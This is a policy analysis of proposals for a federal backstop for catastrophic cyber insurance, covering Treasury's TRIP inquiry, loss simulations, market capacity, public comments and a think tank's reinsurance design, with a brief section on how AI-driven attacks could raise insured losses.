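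War exclusions could shrink the federal payment even if the Secretary certified such an attack. Treasury's share of the physical losses in the Ashburn scenario was about $394 million. If a state had carried out the attack and valid exclusions had removed all the cyber losses, Treasury would have paid at most about that much, and the insured companies would have borne the other $12.9 billion.

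## Is there a catastrophic loss that private insurers cannot carry?

Private insurers could probably pay for the worst cyber year in Treasury's simulations, with about $49 billion of insured losses, though some might fail and others might stop selling cyber cover afterwards. They could hardly pay for a $1 trillion loss, but their policies would cover only a small part of it, so victims would bear most of it anyway.

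### A small market with large limits

US customers paid about $9.1 billion for cyber insurance in 2024, and customers worldwide paid $15.3 billion, according to figures the Federal Insurance Office cites. Cyber premiums are less than 1 percent of all US property and casualty premiums. US cyber premiums rose to $9.46 billion in 2025, according to Hinton's *Cyber Insurance Losses Rise As Prices Keep Falling, NAIC Report Shows* (2026), and the world total passed $16 billion, according to Risk & Insurance's *Global Cyber Insurance Market Holds Stable Outlook Despite Softening Rates* (2026). This growth is slow compared with what the broker Marsh McLennan and the insurer Zurich projected in 2024, which was that the $14 billion market of 2023 would more than double by 2027.

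The limits on US cyber policies add up to about $1.9 trillion. Insurers would owe this maximum only if every customer used up its full limit in the same year, so it is a poor guide to what they are likely to owe. Most attacks couldn't use up even one customer's full limit, because policies have lower limits for particular costs, such as ransom payments.

Insurers' prices show that they are far from expecting such a year. According to Treasury data for 2024, they charged $4.79 billion in premiums for $1.94 trillion of cover, or about $2.50 per $1,000. Claims on 1 percent of that cover would total about $19 billion, four times the premiums.

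### Where the large estimates come from

CISA's *Cost of a Cyber Incident* (2020) gives the widest range, from $2.8 billion to $1 trillion per event. It reviews other people's estimates, so much of the range reflects differences between the hypothetical events.

The top figure matches a scenario that Lloyd's and the University of Cambridge published in 2015, in which hackers damage power generators and black out the north-eastern United States. The estimated cost to the US economy was $243 billion, or more than $1 trillion in the most severe version. Estimated insurance claims ranged from $21 billion to $71 billion, less than a tenth of the economic cost. In 2023 Lloyd's published a larger scenario, in which an attack on a major payments system costs the world $3.5 trillion over five years.

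Currat, Perry and Yong (2026) class the blackout study as deterministic in *Cyber insurance unpacked*, a paper for the Bank for International Settlements and the insurance supervisors' association. The study's modellers chose the target, duration and damage, then calculated the cost. This is a reasonable way to estimate how bad an event could be, but it doesn't give an insurer the probability it needs to set a price.

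Insurers estimate probabilities with stochastic models, which simulate thousands of possible years and count how often losses exceed a given level. Three companies supply most of these models, and their results for the same set of policies can differ. Currat and colleagues explain that the models are hard to check because victims under-report incidents, old data go out of date as technology changes, and no truly systemic event has occurred to test a model against. They conclude that it is unclear whether insurers charge too much or too little. Henderson and colleagues avoid some of these problems by extrapolating from real claims, but their estimate is very imprecise.

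### Treasury's three simulated attacks

The Federal Insurance Office used one of these stochastic models for its June 2026 report. The office used data on the cyber business that 147 insurers reported for 2024 to build synthetic portfolios, which are invented sets of policies that resemble the real ones. The modelling software's database supplied details such as customers' industries, deductibles and waiting periods. The largest portfolio had about two million policies, with coverage limits totalling $1.84 trillion.

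The office then put three portfolios through a different attack each, with 10,000 simulations:

- Attackers break into a leading email provider, encrypt selected customers' data and demand ransoms.
- Attackers break into a certificate authority, a company that vouches for the identity of websites and other systems. They cancel its certificates in bulk, so browsers stop trusting thousands of websites and remote access to company networks fails.
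- A ransomware worm spreads by itself through a newly discovered flaw in an operating system for office computers.

| | Email provider | Certificate authority | Ransomware worm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insurers in the portfolio | 23 small | 13 larger | 61 of all sizes |
| Yearly cyber premiums | $338 million | $2.66 billion | $4.17 billion |
| Average loss per year | $20.5 million | $117.8 million | $238.9 million |
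| Loss at a shorter return period | $51.6 million (1 in 20 years) | $1.6 billion (1 in 50 years) | $3.3 billion (1 in 100 years) |
| 1-in-1,000-year loss | Over $1.7 billion | $13.9 billion | $49.2 billion |

A 1-in-1,000-year loss is the amount that claims have a 0.1 percent chance of exceeding in any one year. For the worm, this loss equals about 12 years of the insurers' cyber premiums but less than 3 percent of their policy limits. The three columns cover different insurers, so comparing them does not show which attack is worst.

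Losses fall unevenly across insurers, which the portfolio totals don't show. One of the 23 small insurers accounts for half of that group's average yearly loss. An attack that the industry could easily absorb might still bankrupt a company like that.

The $49.2 billion figure could be too high because the model ignores exclusions, including those for war, or too low because the portfolio omits the foreign "surplus lines" insurers that write about 22.5 percent of US cyber premiums. The figure also doesn't account for reinsurance, but reinsurance only changes which private company pays.

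The number is also based on very few simulated events. If each simulation represents one year, only about ten of the 10,000 are worse than the 1-in-1,000 level. Running more simulations would reduce the random error, but it wouldn't correct a wrong assumption about how often such worms appear.

Even if the Treasury Secretary certified one of these attacks as terrorism, TRIP might pay little, because insurers' deductibles depend on all their eligible premiums, not just those for cyber. The Federal Insurance Office notes that some deductibles exceed $1 billion. Non-captive insurers' deductibles add up to more than the worm's 1-in-1,000-year loss.

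### Near misses, or proof that the market copes?

No real cyber event has cost insurers close to $49 billion. NotPetya may have cost them $3 billion. WannaCry, another 2017 worm, infected about 300,000 computers and did an estimated $4 billion of damage, but insurers paid only about $60 million of that.

CrowdStrike's faulty update of 19 July 2024 crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's count. Parametrix, a company that monitors cloud services, estimated direct losses of $5.4 billion at the 500 largest US companies, excluding Microsoft, and expected insurance to cover 10 to 20 percent of those losses. The modelling company CyberCube put insured losses worldwide at up to $1.5 billion, about a tenth of a year's global cyber premiums.

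The three largest cloud providers, Amazon, Microsoft and Google, each had a significant outage in 2025. CyberCube initially estimated the insured loss from Amazon's October outage at between $38 million and $581 million.

The Federal Insurance Office describes the CrowdStrike and cloud outages as near misses. People who see them this way use counterfactual analysis, estimating how a small change to a real event would have affected the losses. CrowdStrike withdrew its update after 78 minutes, and the update destroyed no data. An attacker with the same access to customers' machines could have wiped those machines.

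Many policies pay for lost income only after a waiting period, which strengthens this argument. If the waiting period is eight hours, the insurer covers two hours of a ten-hour outage and 26 hours of a 34-hour outage. The second outage lasts 3.4 times as long but costs the insurer 13 times as much. A run of short outages can therefore make insurers look much safer than they are.

Others see the same events as evidence that the market works. Insurers paid the claims and kept competing for customers, whereas after September 11 they began to exclude terrorism. Hinton reports that US cyber insurance prices fell for eight straight quarters up to early 2026, and that insurers' losses rose from 48.7 percent of premiums in 2024 to about 53 percent in 2025. Losses at that level leave room for a profit.

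Both readings can be right, because the market has shown it can absorb events of $1 billion to $3 billion but has never faced one of $50 billion. Falling prices are weak evidence about an event that large, because they show only that insurers are confident or competing hard, and either can happen while the risk is growing.

### How much private capital stands behind these policies?

Cyber insurers pass much of their risk to reinsurers. According to Currat and colleagues, reinsurers received roughly 50 to 75 percent of global cyber premiums between 2022 and 2024, and the five largest reinsurers account for 62 percent of cyber premiums. A catastrophe would therefore hit the same few companies through many different insurers.

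The Foundation for Defense of Democracies (2026) told Treasury that reinsurance cannot solve the accumulation problem because reinsurers "face the same diversification problems" whichever insurers they cover. This is largely true within cyber insurance, but less convincing for a large reinsurer that also covers hurricanes and earthquakes. A worm doesn't make an earthquake more likely, so the same capital can back both kinds of coverage. How much of that capital reinsurers will risk on cyber depends on what they are paid and how much they trust the models.

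Insurers can also sell catastrophe bonds. Investors earn interest on the money they put up, but lose some or all of it if a specified disaster happens. The total for cyber bonds sold under Rule 144A, a US rule for securities that only large institutions may buy, grew from $785 million at the end of 2024 to $1.235 billion a year later, according to a count by the rating agency AM Best cited in the trade publication Artemis. The largest deal to date, for the insurer Beazley, raised $300 million.

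State regulators give a different figure, more than $1.3 billion for 2025. In *Cyber-Insurance Growth Brings Rising Underwriting Risks* (2026), the rating agency Fitch puts cyber at 1.4 percent of a $63 billion market, or about $900 million. By any of these figures, the bonds would cover less than 3 percent of a $49 billion loss.

The bond market could in principle supply far more, since investors held $63.9 billion of catastrophe bonds of all kinds in March 2026, according to Artemis. Fitch says it has not done so because cyber risk is difficult to model well enough to satisfy investors. AM Best expects sales of new cyber bonds to stay modest until the cyber insurance market grows.

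Capacity is tighter for individual large companies. Currat and colleagues cite an anecdotal estimate that a large company can buy at most about $750 million of cover. UnitedHealth put the cost of one attack in 2024 at $2.87 billion, and the attack on Jaguar Land Rover cost an estimated $2.5 billion.

### Does insurance really cover only 1 percent of losses?

The broker Marsh told Treasury that insurance covers 1 percent of economic losses from cyber incidents. The figure appears in many arguments for a backstop. It seems to come from the Global Federation of Insurance Associations, which, according to Insurance Journal (2024), estimated the protection gap (uninsured losses) at $0.9 trillion, or 99 percent of losses.

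The share of cyber losses that insurance covers depends almost entirely on the estimate of total losses, and Currat and colleagues found estimates from about $1 trillion to more than $10 trillion a year. If insurers worldwide pay out about half of their premiums, as US insurers do, claims come to less than $8 billion, or 0.8 percent of the lowest estimate and less than 0.1 percent of the highest. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies uses much smaller figures for the United States. It compares about $3 billion of claims in 2023 with a White House estimate that malicious cyber activity cost $57 billion to $109 billion in 2016. By those figures, insurance covers 3 to 5 percent of losses, although the years do not match.

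Insurance Journal's *Doing its Job* (2026) reports an apparently opposite finding from the broker Willis, that insurance covers a large majority of cyber losses. Willis presumably counted only losses that insured companies had reported to their insurers. The 1 percent figure also includes losses at companies with no policy and losses that nobody claimed for.

Neither figure is evidence that insurers lack the money for a catastrophe. Currat and colleagues attribute the gap more to weak demand than to limited supply. Only 10 to 20 percent of small and medium-sized firms in North America and Europe buy cyber insurance, compared with 60 to 70 percent of large ones. In a 2024 survey, 34 percent of executives at the smallest businesses did not know cyber insurance existed.

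The Foundation for Defense of Democracies argues that accumulation risk keeps prices high, in which case federal reinsurance could increase demand by lowering them. But Swiss Re's *Building a sustainable cyber market in the AI era* (2026) describes a fourth year of falling prices with no increase in the share of companies that buy cover, which suggests that lower prices may not be enough to raise demand.

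### What could AI-run attacks change?

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests AI models on simulated company networks. In *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date* (December 2026), it reported that two OpenAI models took over its hardest network in every completed run, without human help. The network had no deliberately planted way in, so the models had to do original security research. The median cost for GPT-6.2 Astra was $168.

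The test was easier than a real attack in some ways. The models' safeguards were off, a setup error gave them extra access at the start, and nobody was defending the network. AISI also notes that its simulated networks lack defensive software and penalties for setting off alarms. The security company Irregular had earlier found in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* that the model could threaten real systems but did not succeed against fully hardened targets. The model scored 52 percent on evasion, barely above its predecessor's 51 percent. AISI's result makes Irregular's finding about hardened targets less reassuring, but it does not weaken the finding about evasion.

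For an insurer, the price of an attempted attack matters as much as the skill behind it. A gang or a spy agency can break into only so many companies at once because it has a limited number of skilled people. At $168 each, 10,000 attempts would cost about $1.7 million. Many would fail against real defenders, but thousands of companies could then suffer losses at the same time, even if they shared no software.

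AI also finds flaws in widely shared software. Currat and colleagues report that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview found thousands of unknown flaws across every major operating system and browser. When the company announced the model in April 2026, 99 percent of those flaws still had no fix. The same ability helps defenders, and the browser maker Mozilla used it to find and repair 271 flaws. But repairs take time, and companies had fully fixed only 26 percent of the critical flaws on a US government list, down from 38 percent. Meanwhile, the average time before attackers exploit a flaw has fallen from 2.3 years in 2018 to about ten hours. Fitch expects new flaws to outpace repairs in the near to medium term.

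Insurers' claims do not yet show a catastrophe developing. Marsh data link AI to faster attacks and more reported incidents (*AI Advances Coincide With Sharp Rise in Cyber Incidents, Marsh Data Shows*, Insurance Journal, 2026). Allianz's confirmed losses of all kinds from AI remain fairly low, but the head of its AI claims centre calls them "almost certainly just the tip of the iceberg" (Hinton, *AI Losses Are Hiding Inside Other Insurance Claims, Allianz Says*, 2026). Most insurers cannot yet track AI's part in a claim, so the low figures are not very reassuring.

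If AI made worms like Treasury's ten times as likely but no larger, the average yearly loss would rise from $239 million to about $2.4 billion, or 57 percent of the premiums in that portfolio. Insurers already lose about 53 percent of premiums in a year without a catastrophe, so their average losses would exceed premiums even before expenses. The $49.2 billion loss would become roughly a 1-in-100-year event. Insurers might have to double their prices or cut their limits sharply. The tenfold increase is arbitrary, but nobody has the data to rule it out, and the 2024 portfolios predate the AI models that AISI tested.

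### Which losses would be too large?

The insurance industry probably has the resources to absorb a loss of around $50 billion. The September 11 attacks cost insurers $59 billion in 2024 dollars, and the US property and casualty industry now collects more than $1 trillion in premiums a year. The greater danger is that insurers would stop selling cyber cover after such a loss, as they did with terrorism cover after September 11. If so, the case for a backstop at this level is mainly that it would keep cover on sale.

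In Lloyd's highest estimate, insurers would pay $71 billion of the losses from a trillion-dollar blackout, leaving more than $900 billion uninsured. Exclusions for war and infrastructure failure could reduce the insurers' share further. A backstop that reimbursed insurers only for what their current policies cover would therefore cover very little of such a loss. To cover more, the government would have to get insurers to broaden their policies or pay victims directly.

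Estimates of the probability of a catastrophic cyber loss are mostly guesswork, which partly explains why Treasury's commenters disagree about federal action. The risks that private insurers decline to cover are the clearest sign of where they think their limit lies. They compete to cover ransomware and ordinary outages at falling prices, but many refuse to cover a state attack that cripples a country or the failure of its power grid.

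## What did Treasury's inquiry ask, and what has come of it?

In 2022 Treasury asked whether the government should help insure catastrophic cyber incidents, and how. Most commenters who answered the first question said yes, but large insurance trade groups wanted more study. By March 2024 Treasury had decided to explore what form a federal response might take. Two years later it still could not tell GAO when it would finish the assessment it had agreed to prepare for Congress.

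### How the question reached Treasury

Congress started the process in 2019, in the law that last renewed TRIP. Congress ordered GAO to study what cyberattacks on American infrastructure could cost, whether private insurers could price the risk, and whether TRIP's way of sharing losses suited cyberterrorism. GAO also had to recommend how Congress could amend TRIA "to meet the next generation of cyber threats". Treasury reprinted the order in its Federal Register notice.

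GAO reported in June 2022 that companies could not rely on private insurance or TRIP after a systemic attack, because of insurers' exclusions and TRIA's definition of terrorism. In two recommendations, GAO asked the Federal Insurance Office and the cybersecurity agency CISA to assess jointly whether the risks to critical infrastructure, such as power and finance, "warrant a federal insurance response", and to tell Congress the result. Neither recommendation proposed changing TRIA.

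Both agencies agreed. GAO had good reason to involve them, since one monitors insurers and the other advises on threats to infrastructure. But Congress had asked for advice on amending a law, and it received a proposal for another study with no deadline.

Treasury published its request for comment on 29 September 2022. It planned to look mainly at federal insurance responses outside TRIP, while considering how they might fit with it. Comments were first due on 14 November, but a second notice, the Federal Register's *Potential Federal Insurance Response to Catastrophic Cyber Incidents* (2022), extended the deadline to 14 December. Treasury received 59 comments, 55 of them unique, according to the Federal Insurance Office's *Summary of Comments on Request for Comment* (2023).

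The White House then took up the question in its National Cybersecurity Strategy of March 2023. Under the heading "Explore a Federal Cyber Insurance Backstop", it promised to assess whether a federal insurance response was needed and how it might be structured. This gave the inquiry political backing but committed the government only to studying the idea.

### What counts as catastrophic?

In its notice, Treasury listed three broad factors for judging what counts as a catastrophe but gave no figures, and it asked commenters how large a loss should qualify. *Resilience against Catastrophic Cyber Incidents* (2024), an academic analysis of the comments, found that many commenters thought there was too little data to choose a figure. The figures that others chose ranged from $200 million to $100 billion.

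The lower figure is taken from TRIP's trigger. It seems too low, because insurers absorbed larger losses from the CrowdStrike failure of 2024 without federal help. A threshold of $100 billion is about twice the 1-in-1,000-year loss in Treasury's later simulation of a ransomware worm, so a backstop that started there would almost never pay.

Some commenters proposed a threshold based on probability. Insurers generally buy reinsurance for losses expected once in 200 or 250 years, so anything worse could count as catastrophic. This makes sense in principle, but it requires an estimate of the 1-in-200-year loss. The American Academy of Actuaries (2022) told Treasury about a 2019 exercise in which modelling companies received the same portfolio of 46 US companies and the same standard policy. Their results varied significantly, so the threshold would depend heavily on whose model the government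 used.

Commenters also disagreed about whether the attacker's identity should matter. Some thought a state attacker helped make an incident catastrophic, while others wanted to look only at its effects. The Federal Insurance Office noted that some preferred "a pure financial trigger", which would release federal money once losses reached a set amount, whoever had caused them. Nobody would have to wait for an official attribution, but the rule would still need to specify which losses count. If it counted only insured losses, war exclusions could keep the total below the trigger, as they can under TRIP.

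Several commenters wanted clearer definitions before the government created any backstop. One thought nobody could define a catastrophic cyber incident without first clarifying "war-like action" and "infrastructure". The Academy asked for guidance on which attacks are terrorism and which are war, and suggested working through scenarios to see which ones TRIA would cover. These requests seem reasonable, because "war-like action" and "infrastructure" also determine what private policies exclude.

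### Who wanted a federal response?

The academic analysis covered 56 comments, one more than Treasury's count. About 34 commenters addressed whether a federal insurance response was warranted. Of these, 62 percent (about 21) said yes, 12 percent (about four) said no and 26 percent (about nine) gave cautious support.

Treasury's summary also reported support "among most commenters", but the numbers are small and the commenters were self-selected. Many of them would also gain from a backstop, through either cheaper insurance or a smaller share of the worst losses. Taxpayers would bear some of the cost, and only eight comments came from private citizens, a group that included academic experts. *Resilience against Catastrophic Cyber Incidents* concludes that the potential benefits appear sufficient to overcome the disagreement, but a count of opinions cannot establish that they are.

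**Policyholders** gave the strongest support. RIMS, a professional society for corporate risk managers, surveyed its members and found 80 percent in favour of a federal backstop and 10 percent against. Its letter, which appears in InsuranceNewsNet's *Risk & Insurance Management Society Issues Public Comment to Treasury Dept* (2022), supports a backstop mainly because members could not buy enough cover and because insurers might use war exclusions to refuse claims after a catastrophe. Of the surveyed members with limits below $10 million, 73 percent said they would have bought more than $10 million if the premium had been reasonable.

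The first reason has weakened. Prices were near their peak in 2022 and have fallen since, so some of those companies can probably now afford the higher limits. The second reason is still strong. RIMS wrote before the new Lloyd's requirements took effect, and many more cyber policies now exclude at least some state-backed attacks. In a 2022 comment that the Federal Insurance Office quoted in 2026, the American Gas Association similarly complained about policies that limit or remove cover for attacks by states and their affiliates.

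**Insurers and brokers** were more cautious. Four trade groups, including the American Property Casualty Insurance Association (APCIA) and the Council of Insurance Agents and Brokers, argued in a joint letter to Treasury that the market was young, reinsurance was available and new insurers were entering (Wells, 2023, *Industry groups suggest any FIO response to cyber risk needs consideration*). APCIA thought a federal programme might be premature and wanted Treasury to find out first whether there were long-term gaps that private insurers could not fill.

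The letter also mentioned expectations that the market would double every three years. Yearly premiums in the United States grew more slowly, rising 40 percent from $6.5 billion in 2021 to $9.1 billion in 2024. Falling prices explain part of the shortfall, so the amount of cover may have grown faster than premiums.

In its comment to the same inquiry, Lloyd's identified two of the gaps the trade groups had asked about. It told Treasury that the cyber market had "little to no appetite" to cover broad infrastructure outages or state-backed attacks. This weakens the argument that nobody yet knows where the gaps are, though it does not prove that the government should cover them.

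**Reinsurers** commented partly through the Institute of International Finance (IIF), a global association of financial firms whose members include insurers and reinsurers. The IIF (2022) accepted that an extraordinary incident could exhaust private capacity and might justify federal help, but wanted a comprehensive study before anyone made "a definitive judgment". It worried that a badly designed programme would limit the private market's growth or force insurers to cover losses they normally exclude.

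This last concern conflicts with what RIMS wanted. If insurers kept excluding state-backed attacks, a backstop that only reimbursed insurers, as TRIP does, would pay nothing for the attacks that most worried RIMS.

The **American Academy of Actuaries** noted that US property and casualty insurers had just over $1 trillion of surplus, the capital that absorbs unexpected losses, at the end of 2021. That surplus must also cover losses from hurricanes, car accidents and every other risk they insure. The Academy asked Treasury to consider how new the cyber insurance market was, and to encourage more public and private spending on security.

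### Which model, and who would have to join?

Treasury asked whether an existing scheme should serve as the model. The ideas it received included:

- extending TRIP to catastrophic cyber incidents of every kind
- creating a separate programme loosely based on TRIP
- copying Pool Re, Britain's terrorism reinsurer
- copying the National Flood Insurance Program
- setting up a government-sponsored company like the mortgage firm Fannie Mae
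- starting afresh, with no existing programme as a model.

TRIP was the most popular starting point. Among those who answered, 31 percent wanted to use it as a model for a new scheme and 17 percent wanted to extend TRIP itself, while 20 percent opposed using it as a model.

RIMS saw a basic problem with copying TRIP. Congress designed it for attacks in a limited area, such as lower Manhattan, but a cyberattack can spread through a whole industry or across many states. RIMS was willing to accept either an enlarged TRIP or a new programme, as long as it dealt with attacks by nation states. The trade groups objected to certification, which they doubted would work for cyberattacks, and to the duty to offer cover, because they said insurers could not know in advance which cyber perils they would be willing to cover.

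Treasury also asked a question closely related to the duty to offer cover, whether every cyber insurer should have to take part. If joining is voluntary and the government charges everyone the same price, the insurers with the riskiest customers have the most reason to join, and the programme collects less than it needs. Compulsory membership avoids this, but some insurers could leave the cyber market if they dislike the terms.

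Some commenters worried about who would profit from a backstop. According to Captive International, Jason Schupp of the Centers for Better Insurance told Treasury that TRIP was "rife" with gaming. He accused some insurers of failing to disclose fairly what they charge for terrorism cover, and large companies of setting up captive insurers to exploit the programme. He wanted any cyber backstop to exclude captives. Treasury's later exercises give him some support, because captives would have received a large share of the federal money as a result of their low deductibles. But a higher minimum deductible might solve that problem without excluding them.

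### What security should policyholders need?

Commenters came closest to agreement on whether a federal programme should require policyholders to take cybersecurity measures. Two-thirds of those who answered said it should, and only two said it should not. The popular measures were basic, such as multifactor authentication (a second proof of identity besides a password), regular software updates and backups. The two opponents argued that threats change too quickly for fixed rules, which could soon be out of date and hard to amend.

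The IIF wanted the government to pay claims only if the policyholder had followed sound risk management practices. RIMS preferred to let companies choose from existing standards, such as those of the US standards agency NIST, and did not want a new federal one.

RIMS also argued that a backstop would not make companies careless, because 59 percent of the members it surveyed said their insurers required no more security than they already had. This is weak evidence, because those companies had their own reasons to maintain good security while they still bore much of the risk, and a backstop could change that. In the same survey, only 32 percent said they would buy insurance that required better security than they had, and nearly half were unsure. According to InsuranceNewsNet's text of the letter, RIMS also admitted that many small companies, which have no real risk manager, have much weaker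 controls.

### What did Treasury do with the answers?

The Federal Insurance Office presented its summary of the comments on 29 March 2023. It endorsed none of the views and said that it and CISA needed to do more analysis with the White House cyber director's office.

In March 2024 Treasury told GAO that it had completed an initial assessment of the need for a federal response, and that it had decided to explore "the appropriate form" of one with CISA. (Naamane's 2025 statement to Congress says in one passage that Treasury had "begun" this assessment, but her summary and GAO's own page both say "completed".) This is the closest Treasury has come to saying that a federal response is needed, since officials do not usually start work on the form of a programme they have just judged unnecessary. But Treasury had not yet proposed a response, and it left open how large one should be and whom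 it should cover.

Treasury held a conference in May 2024 with three panels of cyber insurance experts. A month earlier, Treasury and the National Science Foundation had invited universities to propose research centres on insuring terrorism and catastrophic cyber risk. The centres would help insurers estimate these risks and advise on how government programmes should treat them. By June 2026 the foundation had issued planning grants to five sites for two proposed centres, but both were still being planned.

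In September 2025 Naamane told a House subcommittee that the joint assessment was still unfinished. She suggested it could cover alternatives to federal insurance as well as how the government might trigger and fund a response. Treasury had given GAO no timetable.

### Why did commenters divide again in 2026?

In March 2026 Treasury asked for comments again, on a narrower subject. It wanted data on cyber losses and ideas for changing TRIP so that more companies would buy cover for cyberterrorism. Most commenters on cyber issues supported TRIP's existing cover for certified cyberattacks, according to the Federal Insurance Office's report of June 2026. They disagreed about catastrophic attacks that the Secretary could not certify. The report gives these six comments as examples of the two sides:

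| Commenter | Whom it represents | What it told Treasury |
|---|---|---|
| AEGIS | Energy utilities, through a mutual insurer | Create a separate backstop, because TRIA was not designed for broader cyber losses |
| Building Owners and Managers Association (BOMA) | Commercial property owners and managers | Write a separate law for cyber risk, and do not expand or reshape TRIP |
| Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD) | A think tank | Create a standalone federal programme of cyber reinsurance |
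| National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC) | State insurance regulators | Cyber cover is not broadly unavailable, as terrorism cover was after September 11 |
| National Association of Mutual Insurance Companies (NAMIC) | Mutual insurers | A small cyber event differs from a large one that involves foreign governments |
| APCIA | Property and casualty insurers | Private insurers are developing ways to deal with large cyber losses |

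The three supporters of a separate scheme have different interests. Utilities are likely targets for foreign governments, and a second energy insurer, EIM, described the reinsurance available for catastrophic cyberterrorism as "limited and uncertain". Building owners depend on TRIP to get financing, so BOMA probably also wants to prevent a debate about cyber risk from complicating TRIP's renewal. FDD is mainly concerned with accumulation risk, which it does not expect the market to solve fast enough.

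Not all of the other three rejected federal help. In its comment, NAMIC did not rule out treating a large foreign attack differently. APCIA conceded that systemic cyber events "remain difficult to model, aggregate, and insure", which is a large part of the argument for a backstop. APCIA's view has changed little since 2022, when it called a federal programme premature.

The regulators' comparison with September 11 is the best argument for waiting. If cyber coverage disappeared, Congress could act then, as it did for terrorism coverage about 14 months after the attacks.

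But this argument is stronger for ordinary cyber cover than for the two gaps Lloyd's named in 2022. The broker Aon told Treasury that insurers increasingly exclude or tightly limit cover for widespread infrastructure failure and for state operations that impair a country. For those losses, some companies already face the kind of shortage the NAIC was looking for.

### Where does federal policy stand?

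Treasury's June 2026 report does not recommend a new cyber programme. It concludes that changes in cyber risk and in the insurance market "highlight the importance of further evaluation", particularly for catastrophic events. The Federal Insurance Office is still examining whether some cyber risks could cause catastrophic losses that most policies don't cover. In 2022, Lloyd's had already told its insurers to exclude some losses from state-backed attacks from standalone cyber policies.

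Treasury appears to have become more cautious. In March 2024 it was exploring what form a response might take, but in April 2026 it told GAO only that it had continued to monitor cyber insurance and had asked for comments on TRIP. The change of administration in January 2025 may partly explain this. The large insurers' trade groups were also not pressing for a new programme, and falling prices made the problem look less urgent.

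GAO lists both of its 2022 recommendations as open and as priorities. In its latest update, from April 2026, GAO says the Department of Homeland Security, CISA's parent department, plans to keep working with Treasury on the assessment. The bills to renew TRIP, as Treasury described them in June, would not create a separate cyber scheme.

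## How could a cyber backstop be designed without rewarding weak security?

A cyber backstop would reward weak security least if companies and insurers kept a real share of every loss, and if insurers paid more when many of their customers depend on the same supplier. The most detailed American proposal includes the first safeguard but not the second. It would also recover federal payments from the cyber insurance market, which is probably too small to repay a very large loss.

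### The Foundation for Defense of Democracies proposal

Nick Leiserson, who once worked for the White House cyber director, wrote the original version, the Foundation for Defense of Democracies' *How a Government Reinsurance Program Can Accelerate Maturation of the Cyber Insurance Market* (2025). The think tank (FDD) sent Treasury a shorter version in May 2026, titled *2026 TRIP Effectiveness Report* (2026). Leiserson wants federal reinsurance for "small catastrophes", meaning incidents that hit many policyholders at once but fall short of war. It would work like this:

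- The programme covers losses that most cyber policies already cover.
- Payments start when one incident causes claims worth about half of the whole market's yearly premiums. A small board of cybersecurity and insurance experts decides which claims belong to the incident.
- Each insurer pays all its claims up to a set amount, called its retention. Above that it pays a small share, such as 10 percent, and the government pays the rest.
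- A cap limits total payouts to some multiple of the market's average premiums over five years. Incidents of $50 billion or more are out of scope.
- The government charges nothing in advance. After a payout it adds surcharges to cyber policies, with a yearly limit, until it has its money back.
- Insurers join voluntarily, though Congress could make membership compulsory after a payout.
- Members share anonymised data on claims and on victims' security, but need not demand particular security measures from customers.

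Leiserson leaves the final figures to Treasury. US cyber premiums were $9.46 billion in 2025, so a threshold of half the market's premiums would be about $4.7 billion. The CrowdStrike failure, with insured losses of up to $1.5 billion worldwide, would have fallen well short. The ransomware worm in Treasury's simulations probably would have qualified, since its 1-in-100-year loss equals 79 percent of the premiums in that portfolio.

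### What should release federal money?

The government could pay only after officials certify the attacker's identity or motive, as TRIP requires. The best argument for this is that defending the country against foreign governments is a public job, so the public should share the cost when the defence fails. Certification also keeps taxpayers from paying for losses caused by ordinary crime and faulty software.

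But officials can take a long time to name an attacker. When hackers halted production at the British carmaker Jaguar Land Rover (JLR) in late August 2025, a loose group of cybercriminals took credit. By June 2026, investigators believed Russians were behind the attack, according to The Star's *A US$2.5bil whodunit* (2026). The Ukrainian news agency UNN (2026) reported in late October 2026 that the British government had still not named anyone. JLR's suppliers could not have waited 14 months for a decision.

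A trigger based on total losses avoids this problem, but someone has to decide which losses to count together. Many unrelated groups exploited Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used software, yet people usually call it one incident. State-linked hackers were the first to exploit a 2021 flaw in Microsoft's email servers, and criminals followed. FDD doubts that any definition could settle such cases, so it wants an expert board to decide them. Insurers would petition the board, and they would have a strong incentive to argue that as many claims as possible belonged to the same incident. The May 2026 comment mentions only an "industry-wide aggregate loss trigger". If that meant all losses in a year, nobody would need to separate incidents, but the government might have to pay for a year of careless underwriting.

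The government could instead measure the outage and pay a preset amount once enough systems had been down for long enough. Money could arrive within days, but no country appears to run such a scheme. The closest example is the five-point scale that Britain's Cyber Monitoring Centre (2025) uses to rate cyber events. About eight weeks after the JLR attack began, the centre placed it in category 3 and estimated that it had cost the UK £1.9 billion and affected more than 5,000 organisations. The cost estimate came quickly, but it was modelled, had a range of £1.6 billion to £2.1 billion, and depended on when JLR would restore full production.

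A trigger based on measured outages can also miss some losses. One tied to cloud services would have missed the CrowdStrike failure, which crashed customers' own computers, and attackers who only copy files cause no outage. Total losses therefore seem the better basis for the final payment. A measured outage might still be useful for releasing an early advance, which insurers would repay if their claims turned out lower.

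### Which losses should it cover?

FDD would exclude war losses because insurers cannot price them. If the law forced insurers to cover these losses, they might charge far more or refuse to join. FDD suggests that the government instead sell war insurance itself or pay for recovery afterwards, as it would after a missile strike.

That is a reasonable division of labour, but it leaves companies without cover for some of the attacks they fear most. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Don't let Congress punt on cyber insurance reform* summarises an article in which Leiserson and his colleague Mark Montgomery name "cyber criminals and adversary states" as their main worry. A scheme limited to what insurers now cover would address the threat from criminals much more than the threat from states.

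FDD partly deals with this by limiting the exclusions that members could use. An insurer could exclude war only where there were "major combat operations" between states or similar bodies and a clear geographic boundary. It could exclude infrastructure failures only if they substantially disrupted an essential service across an area. The most common model clause also excludes peacetime attacks that cripple a country, so many insurers would have to widen their cover to join. That is hard to reconcile with FDD's principle of covering only existing risks. But wider cover would help the victims of another attack like NotPetya, in which most of Merck's losses were in the United States, far from any fighting.

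The Council on Foreign Relations' *Creating a Federally Sponsored Cyber Insurance Program* (Knake, 2016) proposed a broader programme that would pay even if nobody could identify the attacker. Participating companies would have to buy a minimum amount of private insurance first. This design would suit the victims of state attacks better, but the government would take on risks that private insurers have declined to price.

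### Who should pay, join and bear the excess?

If the government charges insurers in advance, it collects money in good years and can pay the programme's running costs. FDD accepts this and adds that a fee might reassure people who see a backstop as a giveaway. It still prefers recoupment after a payout for the first decade or two, because there is too little data to set an accurate fee and because fees would use up capital that the programme is supposed to free.

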